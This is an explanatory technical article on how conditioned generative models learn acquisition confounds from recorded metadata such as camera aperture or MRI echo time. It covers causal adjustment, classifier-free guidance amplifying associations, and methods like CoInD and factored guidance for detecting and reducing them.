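# Acquisition confounds in generative models conditioned on recorded metadata, and how to detect them

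## What a model learns when recorded settings become controls

A generative model is a program that is fitted to a large collection of examples, such as photographs, sounds, medical scans or states of the weather, and produces new samples resembling them. A conditioned generative model also takes an input, c, and produces samples, x, to go with it. The input is often a sentence, but it can also be a number that an instrument stored when it captured the example, such as a camera's aperture or an MRI scanner's echo time. Once a model accepts such a number, its developers can offer it as a control, meaning an input that users can change to produce a stated effect, such as a blurrier background behind a face.

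Recorded settings rarely vary alone. Owners of different kinds of camera tend to shoot at different apertures, and hospitals with different makes of scanner tend to run different protocols. An acquisition confound is a property of the instrument, site or scene that varied with a setting during collection and also affects the data. A model can learn the confound's effect as part of the setting's effect. When a user then moves the control, the output changes in a way that the setting alone would not have caused, sometimes in the opposite direction to the setting's real effect.

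### From file header to slider

Cameras and scanners save acquisition metadata, a record of how they captured each sample, in the files they produce. Photographs usually store it in the EXIF format, which two Japanese industry associations, JEITA and CIPA, maintain jointly. JEITA's *Exchangeable image file format for digital still cameras* (2024) dates the first edition to October 1995. EXIF tags can record the aperture, exposure time, lens, camera model and focus distance, but Shrivastava, Barnes and colleagues (2025) note in *Fine-grained Defocus Blur Control for Generative Image Models* that the focus distance is typically missing or unreliable.

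Medical scanners use a standard called DICOM. Its *Information Object Definitions* (2024) defines Echo Time as the milliseconds between the middle of the pulse that excites the tissue and the peak of the resulting echo, and Repetition Time as the milliseconds from the start of one pulse sequence to the start of the next. Changing these times changes which tissues look bright in the scan.

Such a record is easy to turn into an input. Developers can write the value into the caption that accompanies each training image, or convert it into a vector of numbers (an embedding) that the network receives alongside the image. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (Avci, Borges and colleagues, 2026) does both in sequence for brain MRI. Each scan's DICOM tags fill a fixed sentence template with slots for the scanner's manufacturer, model and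 field strength and for the echo and repetition times. A text encoder turns the sentence into a vector, and a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in steps, produces a whole brain volume to match it. The archive held 169,634 volumes from 40,005 patients. A user of such a model can change the echo time in the sentence, leave the other slots as they are, and generate a new brain volume.

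Training of this kind needs only samples and their records, not repeated captures of the same thing under different settings. This makes the data cheap to collect but the training risky. *Generative Photography* (Yuan, Wang et al., 2024) points out that photographic datasets usually lack pictures of the same scene at several settings, and that a single picture at 50 mm and f/8 gives little idea of how the scene would look at 16 mm and f/4. The model therefore has to learn the effect of changing a setting by comparing pictures that different people took of different things with different equipment.

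### Finding a setting and imposing one

The observational distribution, p(x | c), describes samples among the cases where c was recorded. The interventional distribution, p(x | do(c)), describes what samples would look like if someone set c from outside, regardless of what usually accompanies it. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) explain in *The Effects of Interventions* that conditioning on a value selects a subset of cases without changing the world, while intervening fixes the value so that its usual causes no longer affect it. For example, ice cream sales and violent crime both rise in hot weather, so a day of low sales is probably a day of low crime, but closing every ice cream shop would not change the crime rate.

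*CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder et al., 2017) applied the distinction between conditioning on a label and intervening on it to image generators. In face photographs labeled "mustache", nearly everyone is a man, but if a mustache were added regardless of who is in the picture, about half the results should be women. Likewise, a collection of bird photographs has no eagles among its blue birds, but painting every bird blue would produce blue eagles.

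The two distributions are the same when nothing that influenced the setting also influenced the sample. Randomisation ensures this. If every photograph's aperture had been chosen by coin toss, the f/2 and f/8 pictures would differ systematically only in the effects of aperture. The distributions can also match without randomisation, if the setting and the image share no cause. In archives they usually do not match, because habit, equipment and the choice of what to keep link settings to confounds.

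### Two apertures and two kinds of camera

As an invented example, suppose a training set contains 1,000 photographs, some from phones and some from cameras with large sensors. Of these, 500 are at f/2, a wide aperture, and 500 are at f/8, a narrow one. The f-number is the focal length of the lens divided by the diameter of its opening. Background blur here means the width, in pixels, of the disc into which a distant point of light spreads.

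| Invented data | Photographs at f/2 | Blur at f/2 | Photographs at f/8 | Blur at f/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 480 | 2 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Large-sensor cameras | 20 | 12 | 480 | 3 |
| All photographs | 500 | 2.4 | 500 | 2.9 |

Weighted by the counts, the average blur in the bottom row is (480 × 2 + 20 × 12) / 500 = 2.4 at f/2 and (20 × 0.5 + 480 × 3) / 500 = 2.9 at f/8. Opening the aperture therefore seems to reduce the blur slightly, although it multiplies the blur by four with either kind of camera. A model that learned p(x | c) perfectly would reproduce the bottom row. Its output would look like phone photographs 96% of the time at f/2 but only 4% of the time at f/8, so a user moving the control would mostly be switching between kinds of camera. This would also change the noise, colour or subject wherever these differ between the two kinds of picture.

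The figures in the table are invented, but the optics behind them are real. In an idealised lens, as Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBokeh*, set out, a point away from the plane of focus spreads into a disc whose width in pixels is approximately

blur = f² × R / (N × W) × (1/S₁ − 1/S₂)

where f is the focal length, N the f-number, R the width of the image in pixels, W the width of the sensor, S₁ the distance in focus and S₂ the distance of the point. (For points nearer than the plane of focus the result is negative, and only its size matters.) Going from f/8 to f/2 divides N by four and so multiplies the blur by four. The camera enters through f²/W. A small sensor needs a short lens to take in the same view, since, as *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) explains, sensor size and field of view together determine the focal length. A phone might have a sensor 6 mm wide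 behind a 4.5 mm lens, where a large camera with the same view has 36 mm and 27 mm. Its f²/W is then 3.4 mm against 20.3 mm, a sixth as much. With an image 4,000 pixels wide, focus at about 3.4 metres and a very distant background, the formula gives exactly the table's four values.

Phones blur little even at a wide aperture because the f-number is a ratio, so f/2 on a 4.5 mm lens is an opening only about 2 mm across. *The First Controllable Bokeh Rendering Challenge at NTIRE 2026* (2026) describes optical background blur on smartphones as barely noticeable for this reason, and says the effect has to come from software. Close subjects can still blur, however. *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* (2026), for which researchers took 100 photographs with a Samsung phone, reports that significant defocus typically occurs for objects nearer than 0.3 metres. This fits the formula, in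 which blur grows as S₁ shrinks.

### Averaging over the confound

To find what the aperture does, one has to stop the mix of cameras from changing along with it. Write z for the kind of camera. The observational distribution is an average over z with weights that depend on the setting:

p(x | c) = Σ_z p(x | c, z) p(z | c)

Under an intervention two things stay as they were. The overall proportion of each kind of camera, p(z), does not move, because choosing an aperture does not turn a phone into anything else. Nor does the way a given camera at a given aperture forms an image, p(x | c, z). And since the intervention cuts the link between camera and aperture, the weights no longer depend on c. What remains is the adjustment formula, which Pearl, Glymour and Jewell derive from these same steps:

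p(x | do(c)) = Σ_z p(x | c, z) p(z)

In the invented data each kind of camera took 500 of the 1,000 photographs, so both weights are one half. The average blur is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 7 at f/2 and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.75 at f/8. If the collector had taken 250 photographs in each of the four cells, the recorded averages would have been 7 and 1.75 without adjustment.

The size of these figures depends on the mix of cameras in the population, and with four phones to every large camera they would be 4 and 1. Which figure is larger doesn't depend on the mix, as long as both apertures are given the same weights. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, cites a theorem that an action that makes an event more likely in every subpopulation also makes it more likely overall, provided the action doesn't change the subpopulations' relative sizes. The recorded averages don't meet this condition,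 because phones go from 4% of the pictures at one aperture to 96% at the other.

One can also use a formula of this kind to sample images, by drawing a kind of camera from the overall proportions, ignoring the aperture, and then drawing an image from a model conditioned on both the camera and the aperture. Rahman and Jordan (2024) generalise this method in *Conditional Generative Models are Sufficient to Sample from Any Causal Effect Estimand*. By chaining conditional models in the right order, one can sample any interventional distribution that the observational data and a known causal graph (a diagram of what influences what) determine, even in some cases with unobserved confounders.

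A trend that reverses when the data are split, as in the table, is known as Simpson's reversal. Pearl points out that the figures alone cannot settle whether to use the split table or the combined one, because the choice depends on how the data arose. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work through a drug trial in which women took the drug more often than men and recovered less often. Adjusting for sex gives a recovery rate of 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without, although the raw totals make the drug look harmful. If the third variable is instead blood pressure at the end of the study, which the drug altered, adjusting for it gives the wrong answer because it removes part of the drug's effect. Similarly, a camera in an automatic mode may shorten the exposure when the photographer opens the aperture. Exposure time is then a consequence of the aperture, so anyone who wants the aperture's whole effect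 in that mode, including its effect on motion blur, should not adjust for exposure time. The kind of camera was settled before anyone chose an aperture, so adjusting for it does not remove any of the aperture's effect.

Two further requirements are harder to meet. First, the variables in z must account for everything that influenced both the setting and the image. If photographers with large cameras also chose more distant backgrounds, z must include more than the kind of camera. Second, the data must have overlap, meaning that they include every combination of setting and confound one wants to ask about. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, explicitly assume both for their method. The invented example has overlap because it includes 20 phone photographs at f/8. A real archive may contain no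 such pictures, since most phones have a fixed, wide aperture.

A network will produce an output even for a combination that was absent from its training data. Kocaoglu and colleagues, for example, obtained convincing images of women with mustaches from a model trained without any. Anyone can judge such a face by looking at it, but a plausible picture doesn't show whether a phone at f/8 should blur the background by 0.5 pixels or by 1.

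### Imitating photographs and offering a control

For some purposes, p(x | c) is still the right distribution to learn. Someone who wants synthetic pictures that resemble what people upload with "f/2" in the file should get phone pictures 96% of the time, if the uploads look like the invented data. Similarly, a hospital may want artificial scans with the usual mixture of scanners and protocols to test software that will be used on that mixture. The adjusted distribution would be a mistake in both cases because it would fill the sample with combinations that seldom occur.

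The model in the example also fully meets its training objective. Kocaoglu and colleagues prove that the best possible solution for their generator reproduces the distribution of the data given the label, which is the general aim of conditional training. More photographs from the same sources and a larger network would bring the output closer to 2.4 and 2.9, but not to 7 and 1.75.

The problem arises when a developer puts the same input on a slider labelled "aperture", because the developer is then making a claim about p(x | do(c)). Shrivastava and colleagues say that a user who raises the f-number wants the same scene with less blur. Sakurai and Yamanishi likewise aim for accurate generation when each condition can be set independently, and say explicitly that they are not trying to imitate the mixture in the training data. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, Shanghai AI Laboratory's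 Physical Intelligence Team (2026) asks that the models robots use to plan their actions predict how the environment changes under intervention as well as how observations vary together. A developer who has only p(x | c) could accurately label the slider "typical of photographs recorded at this aperture", but few photographers would find that control useful.

The claim that a slider correctly edits a single picture is stronger still. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes interventions, which concern a population, from counterfactuals, which concern a single case, such as how this photograph would have looked at f/2. A model could get the average blur right at every aperture and still replace the dog in the foreground each time the user moved the slider. Shrivastava and colleagues report that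 an earlier model conditioned on EXIF values struggled to keep its scenes intact. If every picture changed as it should, the averages would also be right, so a control that gets p(x | do(c)) wrong must also edit some individual photographs incorrectly.

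## How training and guidance build the association into the control

A diffusion model learns to find the noise in a spoiled picture. During training, the program takes a picture x and its recorded setting c from the archive, picks a noise level t at random, draws some random noise ε, and mixes picture and noise:

x_t = a_t × x + b_t × ε

At low noise levels a_t is close to one and b_t close to zero, so the picture stays almost intact. At the highest level only noise remains. The network receives x_t, t and c and returns an estimate of the noise, ε̂(x_t, t, c). The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is the average squared error of that estimate:

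loss = E‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t, c)‖²

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in many small steps. The training loss is computed only on pictures as they were taken, and no term in it depends on how the same scene would have looked with a different setting.

### The lowest possible loss

A noisy picture could have come from many different clean pictures, each with different noise on top. Under squared error the best estimate is the mean over those possibilities, ε* = E[ε | x_t, t, c]. The loss of any network then splits into two parts:

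loss = E‖ε − ε*‖² + E‖ε* − ε̂‖²

The first part is the same for every network. The second is zero only when the network matches ε*, so training improves the network only by bringing it closer to ε*. That target is an average over the pictures recorded at c, in the same proportions as in the archive. At the highest noise levels, x_t carries almost no information about the picture, so the estimate of the clean picture implied by ε* is close to the plain average of everything recorded at that setting. In the invented archive of the last section, phones took 96% of the pictures in the f/2 average.

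Matching ε* at every noise level determines the whole distribution of outputs. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains that ε* divided by −b_t gives the direction in which noisy pictures recorded at c become more common, and that a sampler that follows these directions exactly turns noise into the conditional data distribution. The best solution is therefore p(x | c), the observational distribution.

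Training to a lower loss cannot remove a confound, because a network that sampled from p(x | do(c)) would have a higher loss wherever that distribution differs from p(x | c). Its loss would also be higher on held-out pictures from the same archive. A developer who keeps the version with the lowest validation loss therefore keeps the one that has learned the confound most accurately.

In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) prove a version of this for models with several inputs, any of which the user may leave blank. If the user supplies only c, the best solution weights the possible values of each blank attribute z by p(z | c) from the training data. These weights match the p(z) in the adjustment formula only if c and z were independent in that data.

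### Giving the network the confound

If the archive records the kind of camera, a developer can supply it as a second input, z. The network then has a separate target, E[ε | x_t, t, c, z], for each combination of setting and camera. The loss weights each combination by how often it occurs, but the weights don't change the target within a combination. With enough data and a large enough network, a user can hold z fixed, change c, and see the effect of the setting alone.

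Real networks fall short of this for rare combinations. All combinations share one set of parameters, and a combination that makes up 2% of the pictures supplies only about 2% of the training examples. Sakurai and Yamanishi warn that generators produce distorted samples for combinations that seldom appear. A combination that never appears has zero weight in the loss, so the network can produce anything for it without raising the loss. The output then depends on the architecture and on how the network generalises from neighbouring combinations.

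Gaudi and colleagues measured how much this matters, using pictures of handwritten digits in ten colours. They trained the same kind of diffusion model on three versions of the data:

- With uniform support, every pairing of digit and colour was equally common.
- With non-uniform support, every pairing occurred, but each digit had two favoured colours with a probability of about 0.25 each, against 0.0625 for each of the other eight.
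- With partial support, each digit appeared only in its favoured colours, which left 81 of the 100 pairings out of the data.

They then requested digit-colour pairings in two ways. In joint sampling, the network received both inputs at once. In composed sampling, they ran it with the digit alone and with the colour alone, then added the two effects. A separate classifier, about 99% accurate on digits and 100% on colours, checked whether each picture had the requested digit and colour. For partial support, they tested only the missing pairings.

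Their independence test examines the network itself, using the classifier implicit in a diffusion model. To classify a picture, one adds noise to it, has the network remove the noise under each possible label, and takes the label with the smallest error as the most probable. Gaudi and colleagues used this method to compute the probability of each digit-colour pair, then compared it with the product of the separate probabilities for digit and colour. The divergence between the two is zero if the model treats digit and colour as independent once the picture is known.

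| Training data | Divergence from independence | Correct, joint sampling | Correct, composed sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pairing equally common | 0.16 | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| Every pairing present, some favoured | 0.30 | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Favoured pairings only | 2.75 | 33.14% | 7.40% |

They name the Jensen–Shannon divergence as their measure, but its usual form cannot exceed one bit, so 2.75 must be on some other scale. The divergence is therefore best read as a ranking.

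In the joint result for non-uniform data, a strong association between digit and colour did no visible harm as long as every pairing occurred and the network received both inputs. This is reassuring for anyone with a complete record. In the composed result, where each input had to work on its own, the network had learned "4" together with the colours that usually accompany a 4, and adding a colour did not always override them. A camera control is in a similar position if its developer never supplied the device as an input.

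Leaving the colour unspecified showed the same thing more directly. When Gaudi and colleagues asked the model trained on non-uniform data for a 4 and specified nothing else, the colours of the results had an entropy of 1.71 bits. Ten equally common colours would give 3.32 bits and the training proportions give 3.0, so the model's colours were much less varied than those in its data. The ideal solution to the denoising loss would have matched the 3.0 bits, so something else must have made the association stronger than it was in the data.

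How well the models guessed missing combinations varied widely between datasets. In computer-rendered scenes with six labelled properties, an ordinary model got 95.88% of the unseen combinations right, against 33.14% for the digits. When Gaudi and colleagues removed all the smiling men from a set of celebrity photographs, only 2.51% of the pictures requested as "smiling" and "male" were both. A developer whose archive is missing a combination can't tell in advance which of these results to expect.

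### The loss term in CoInD

To improve on this, Gaudi and colleagues add a second term to the loss, with a weight λ. At each training step the program picks two attributes, c₁ and c₂, and runs the network with both, with each alone, and with neither (written ∅). The added term is

‖ε̂(c₁, c₂) − ε̂(c₁) − ε̂(c₂) + ε̂(∅)‖²

The interaction between the two inputs is zero when supplying both changes the noise estimate by the sum of the changes each makes alone. This holds for the true distribution if the two attributes are independent in the population and also independent given the picture, which is the assumption behind the method.

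Suppose the data form clusters in a plane, centred at (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the cluster at (1, 1) is missing. Composed sampling from an ordinary model puts a spurious blob between the second and third clusters. With the term, the effects must add, so the missing centre has to be (1, −1) + (−1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (1, 1), which is correct.

The answer is correct only because the effects add in this case. If x were the blur width in the two-aperture example and the phone pictures at f/8 were missing, the same sum would give 2 + 3 − 12 = −7 pixels instead of 0.5. Aperture multiplies blur, so the sum works for the logarithm of the blur width but not for the width itself. A developer who fills gaps this way needs a reason, from optics or elsewhere, to believe that the effects add in the form the network uses to represent them.

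On the coloured digits, the added term raised composed accuracy from 86.10% to 99.95% with non-uniform data. With partial data, it raised composed accuracy from 7.40% to 52.38% and joint accuracy from 33.14% to 68.82%, though some unseen pairings came out right more than 90% of the time and others almost never. The term helped less on the faces. Joint accuracy for smiling men rose from 2.51% to 8.63%, while composed accuracy fell slightly, from 10.55% to 8.79%. If the weight λ is very large, the network satisfies the independence term by ignoring its inputs.

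Developers have to apply CoInD during training, and it needs labels for every attribute it separates. It can help with a recorded confound, but if nobody recorded the confound, there is no c₂ to supply and the term cannot be computed. Reweighting the training examples is another way to repair the problem.

### Guidance as a power

Developers usually go further than p(x | c) when they sample. Classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced in 2022, strengthens the influence of the input by a chosen weight, w. During training the program blanks out the input for a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to denoise both with c and without it. At each sampling step the program runs the network both ways and exaggerates the difference:

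ε̂_w = ε̂(x_t, t, ∅) + w × [ε̂(x_t, t, c) − ε̂(x_t, t, ∅)]

With w = 0 the input has no effect, and with w = 1 this is ordinary conditional sampling. Larger weights make the requested property more evident and the pictures cleaner, at some cost in variety. (Some papers subtract one from the weight, so that 0 means ordinary conditional sampling.)

By Bayes' rule, the difference in the brackets corresponds to the gradient of log p(c | x), the log probability that a classifier would assign to the setting after seeing the picture. Guidance therefore aims at the distribution

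p_w(x | c) ∝ p(x) × p(c | x)^w

The conditional and unconditional estimates together imply a classifier, although no separate one exists. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) describes w > 1 as giving more weight to the points that this classifier assigns to c. The implied classifier can use any clue in the picture. If a grain pattern usually goes with a setting, p(c | x) is higher for pictures with that grain, and raising p(c | x) to a power favours them further.

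An invented case shows how fast this grows. Suppose two types of device, A and B, each took half of the pictures, and that a control has two settings, low and high, which are also equally common. Device A used the high setting for 70% of its pictures and device B for 30%. Suppose also that the setting leaves no trace of its own, so that a picture reveals it only through the device. Then p(high | x) is 0.7 for any picture from A and 0.3 for any picture from B. Under guidance, the share of A among pictures generated at "high" is

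0.5 × 0.7^w / (0.5 × 0.7^w + 0.5 × 0.3^w) = 1 / (1 + (3/7)^w)

| Weight w (invented case) | Device A at "high" | Device A at "low" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| 2 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 69 points |
| 3 | 92.7% | 7.3% | 85.4 points |
| 7.5 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.7 points |

The setting has no effect on the device, so the correct difference is zero in every row. Training turns the 70-to-30 association into a 40-point change when the user moves the control. At a guidance weight of w = 3, the association becomes about 93 to 7, and at w = 7.5 the control in effect switches between devices. Lowering the weight below 1 shrinks the false effect but also weakens the input's overall influence, and at w = 0 the control does nothing.

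At the opposite extreme, the setting can be identified perfectly from the picture. Then p(c | x) is 1 for every picture taken at c and 0 for every other. Raising 1 or 0 to a positive power leaves it unchanged, so the shares stay at 70 and 30 for any positive guidance weight. The confound from training remains, but guidance does not add to it.

Most settings fall between these extremes. Suppose that, in the same invented case, the blur also indicates the setting correctly 90% of the time with either device. At w = 3, the share of A at "high" is then about 77%. If the blur is correct 99% of the time, the share is about 71%. Guidance therefore does the most harm to controls whose proper effect is faint, because the confound then provides most of the evidence about the setting.

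The same reasoning applies to the scene. A wide aperture is obvious in a portrait with distant trees behind the subject but nearly invisible in a photograph of a flat wall. A guided model will therefore tend to favour portraits when a user requests a wide aperture, even if photographers had chosen their apertures at random.

### How closely samplers follow the formula

The table gives the target distribution of guidance, p_w, which real samplers only approximate. This is because the program applies the power at every noise level, and sharpening noisy pictures isn't the same as sharpening clean pictures and then adding noise. For diffusion models that fill in masked symbols, *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that the sampled distribution differs from the one the formula gives at every guidance weight above that of ordinary conditional sampling,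 even when exact calculations replace the trained network.

Pfrommer and colleagues derived the guided distribution exactly for a simplified case. The conditional data form several clusters of the same width, equally far from a common centre, and the unconditional model is a single cluster of that width at the centre. In this case, guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the centre by the weight and also concentrates the samples around one point, the picture that the sampler produces if it starts from zero noise. In one dimension, clusters centred at −3 and 3 move to −9 and 9 at a weight of 3, before the concentration pulls some of their mass back inwards. The paper also reports both effects in large pretrained image models. For a camera control, this suggests that guidance can also exaggerate the intended effect, giving more blur than any lens in the archive produced at that setting.

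Measurements support the general trend in the invented table. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on data with a deliberate association, such as digits whose background colour matched the digit in 90% or 99% of cases. They then varied the sampling settings without changing the trained network. The share of generated pictures that followed the association rose with the guidance weight, and at high weights it exceeded the share in the training data. For the digits, they measured the colour directly from the pixels, so the effect could not have come from a second network.

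At low guidance weights and with few sampling steps, the share fell below that in the training data. Roos and colleagues suggest that coarse steps introduce numerical errors that push some samples towards rarer combinations. They also requested portraits of a lawyer from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a large public model. The share that a vision-language model judged to be men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and grew with the number of steps. The strength of an association in the output therefore depends on both the network and the sampler, and a figure measured at one guidance weight may not hold at another.

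### Separate weights for separate inputs

Models with several inputs face a further problem. Ordinary guidance applies one weight to all of them, so a user who wants a stronger change in one attribute also strengthens the attributes that were supposed to stay as they were. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, call this attribute amplification, and propose giving each group of attributes its own weight:

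p_w(x | c) ∝ p(x) × p(c₁ | x)^w₁ × p(c₂ | x)^w₂

In their main experiments, c₁ holds the attribute that the user changes and anything it causes, and c₂ holds everything that should stay the same. At each step the program runs the network with neither group, with c₁ alone and with c₂ alone. It then multiplies each group's effect by that group's weight and adds the results. This takes three runs per step instead of two and needs no change to the training objective, but each attribute needs its own part of the input vector so that the program can blank out the others.

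Xia and colleagues tested the method by editing real pictures. They converted each picture into the noise that would regenerate it, changed one attribute, and generated the picture again. A trained classifier then scored how clearly the results showed each attribute, as an area under the curve (AUC), where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. They report changes in AUC relative to sampling with w = 1. A rise for an unedited attribute means the pictures show its existing value more strongly than they do at w = 1.

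In mammograms, the attributes were breast density and the presence of circular skin markers, which radiographers stick on before the scan. When Xia and colleagues changed the density with an ordinary weight of 3, the marker score rose by 5.3 points, and an example image shows extra circles on the breast. When they used separate weights of 3 for density and 1.2 for markers, the marker score fell by 1.3 points, while the density score rose about as much as before.

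The chest X-rays had labels for sex, race and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Changing the sex raised the effusion score by 10.7 points under ordinary guidance at a weight of 3, and by 0.6 under the factored form. The race score changed by +17.3 and −1.1 points respectively. (One summary table in the paper gives 10.7 as the average over the unchanged attributes, but the detailed results show that it is the figure for effusion alone. The average of the two would be 14.0.) The intended change in sex was about equally strong under both forms, at +7.5 and +7.6. A researcher using ordinary guidance to study how sex affects the appearance of a chest X-ray would also have seen exaggerated signs of disease.

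Xia and colleagues attribute the amplification to the guidance mechanism, not merely to associations in the data. The mammogram results support this explanation well. Density and markers had a correlation of only −0.04 in the dataset, so the network had hardly any association to learn. The trained network also stayed the same while the guidance weights changed. With the density weight fixed at 2.5, raising the marker weight from 1.0 to 2.5 moved the marker score steadily from 3.4 points below the baseline to 4.7 above it, nearly the same as the 4.8 under ordinary guidance at 2.5.

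This mechanism differs from the one in the invented device case, where the model had a single input and guidance on that input strengthened a hidden property associated with it. In the mammograms, the marker was itself an input, and it grew stronger because its own weight increased. Factored guidance can address the mammogram problem by lowering that weight, but it can't correct for an unrecorded device, which has no input and therefore no weight. In the device case, the shares at w = 3 would still be 93 and 7.

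The method also takes the causal grouping as given, so somebody has to know which attributes the change should affect. It assumes that the groups are independent of each other given the noisy picture, so Xia and colleagues advise keeping strongly entangled attributes in one group. Their results for celebrity faces suggest what happens when this assumption holds less well. In that dataset "male" and "young" had a correlation of −0.33, while the other pairs were only weakly related. When they changed age with a weight of 2.5 and left the other attributes at 1.0, the score for smiling fell by 4.1 points and the score for sex by 9.8. Strengthening "young" probably also strengthened the female appearance that accompanied it in the data, which worked against the input for sex. Raising the weight on the unchanged attributes to 1.2 reduced the fall for sex to 3.8 points, but Xia and colleagues had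 to find such weights by trial and error.

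## Finding what varied together when the data were collected

A developer can give a confound its own input, or its own guidance weight, only after somebody has noticed the confound. The search begins with the archive, before anyone generates a sample, because the file headers and the people who collected the data hold most of the evidence. A confound table keeps the findings in order. Each row pairs one control with one property that varied with it, and the remaining columns give:

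- the route by which the two came to vary together
- the strength of the association
- the combinations that are missing or rare
- the change one would expect in a sweep if the model had learned the confound

A sweep is a series of generated samples in which one control changes and every other input stays the same. The last column is a prediction, so whoever builds the table should write it before running the sweep, because almost any change is easy to explain physically afterwards.

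A developer can use file headers to find many of the variables to tabulate against each control. *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) sorts EXIF tags by what they reveal about a photograph. Make and model identify the device, the software tag points to later editing, the time stamp gives the season and time of day, the location tag gives the kind of place, and the flash tag suggests dim or artificial light.

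Some factors that varied together can be identified only by asking people. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) sets out six steps for anyone training a diagnostic model. The first is to gather enough information to "reconstruct the full story of the dataset", and the last is to draw a causal diagram. The steps include asking who the patients were, which sites, devices and protocols produced the scans, and whether anyone discarded some of them. The same questions apply to a generative model, and few scan headers contain all the answers. A radiographer may know, for instance, that the department uses a quicker protocol for patients who cannot lie still.

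### A common cause

ISO sets how strongly a camera amplifies the signal from its sensor. Photographers and automatic programs raise it in dim scenes, which also contain more lamps, more interiors and fewer landscapes than bright ones. A model that learned p(x | c) from such pictures would turn day into night as the user raised the ISO.

Noise is harder to attribute to a cause. In *A Contrastive Pre-trained Foundation Model for Deciphering Imaging Noisomics across Modalities*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on clean images with artificial noise added, so that it could estimate five kinds of noise from an image's pixels alone. In a large set of smartphone photographs, most kinds of noise rose with ISO and fell with brightness. The team then used SHAP, which divides a fitted prediction among its inputs. This gave shutter speed 46% of the influence on directional noise and brightness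 35%. Because these shares describe how a predictor uses its inputs, they don't measure how much noise would appear if someone raised the ISO without changing the lighting, which is what the user of an ISO control wants to know.

Choosing each picture's ISO at random would remove this source of confounding, because dim scenes would then be no more common at ISO 3200 than at ISO 100.

Scene brightness is seldom in the header, but one can often work it out. A camera that meters normally chooses its settings to satisfy

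N² / t = L × S / K

where N is the f-number, t the exposure time in seconds, L the average brightness of the scene, S the ISO and K a constant of the light meter. Solving for L shows that a scene taken at f/8, 1/250 second and ISO 100 was about 4,300 times as bright as one taken at f/2, 1/30 second and ISO 3200. The estimate fails for pictures that someone deliberately under- or overexposed.

### Equipment that comes as a bundle

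The camera in the invented two-aperture example is also a common cause, because it influences both the aperture and the picture. Bundled equipment still needs to be treated as a separate route because changing the device changes many properties at once (sensor, lens, processing software, typical owner), and a device may not support some settings at all.

Most phone lenses have had a single fixed aperture, but this is starting to change. *The iPhone 18 Pro's camera has a variable aperture* (Shanklin, 2026) reports on a phone whose user can alter the aperture, and *iPhone 18 Pro camera* (Stout) calls this a first for the iPhone range. New photographs from such phones can supply some of the missing combinations, within the range their lenses allow, but they don't change the photographs already in an archive.

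Hospitals choose scanner settings together, as protocols. The brain scans that Avci and colleagues collected from two London hospital trusts had 21,660 distinct configurations, with about eight scans for each. Many configurations differed only trivially, so the researchers merged them by dividing echo time and repetition time into a joint grid of 20 by 20 cells, then grouping scans that shared a cell and matched on seven other tags, such as scanner model, imaging plane and flip angle. This left 1,415 groups, whereas the 400 timing cells, three imaging planes and only three scanner models would allow 3,600 combinations. Some of the missing combinations make no physical sense, because echo time is normally shorter than repetition time. But a user who freely chooses settings for a model trained on this archive will still often request a combination that none of its scanners used.

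Sites can also add features unrelated to the scan. *Causality-inspired Single-source Domain Generalization for Medical Image Segmentation* (Ouyang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites a network that seemed to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but was using a hospital's mark on the image. Because of how researchers had selected the data, the mark was more common on the X-rays of sick patients.

Randomising a setting stops it from varying with the device only if every device can use every setting. A phone with a fixed aperture, for example, cannot be set to f/8. Randomisation is possible in principle with scanners, but Ouyang and colleagues call it unrealistic to scan a fixed group of patients under every possible acquisition process, and they simulate the differences instead.

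### A setting that changes two things

Opening the aperture enlarges the blur disc and also lets in more light. Light grows with the area of the opening, so going from f/8 to f/2 multiplies the width of the blur by 4 and the light by 16. Because the aperture causes both effects, they change together however the photographer chooses it, and randomising it would only give a more accurate measurement of the two combined. Separating them requires varying a second setting to cancel one of the effects, and that setting has side effects too.

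| What happens to the other settings | From f/8 to f/2, besides four times the blur |
|---|---|
| Shutter and ISO stay the same | The picture receives 16 times the light |
| Shutter shortens from 1/60 to 1/960 second, ISO stays the same | Brightness stays the same and moving objects smear a sixteenth as far |
| ISO drops from 1600 to 100, shutter stays the same | Brightness stays the same and noise falls |

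"The effect of aperture" can therefore mean at least two things. With all else fixed, it is the difference between p(x | do(f/2, 1/60 s, ISO 100)) and p(x | do(f/8, 1/60 s, ISO 100)), which includes a large change in brightness. Under automatic exposure, it is the difference between p(x | do(f/2)) and p(x | do(f/8)) when the camera still chooses the shutter speed or the ISO. In aperture-priority mode, for example, the camera picks a shutter speed to suit the aperture the photographer sets, so the brightness hardly changes but the motion blur does.

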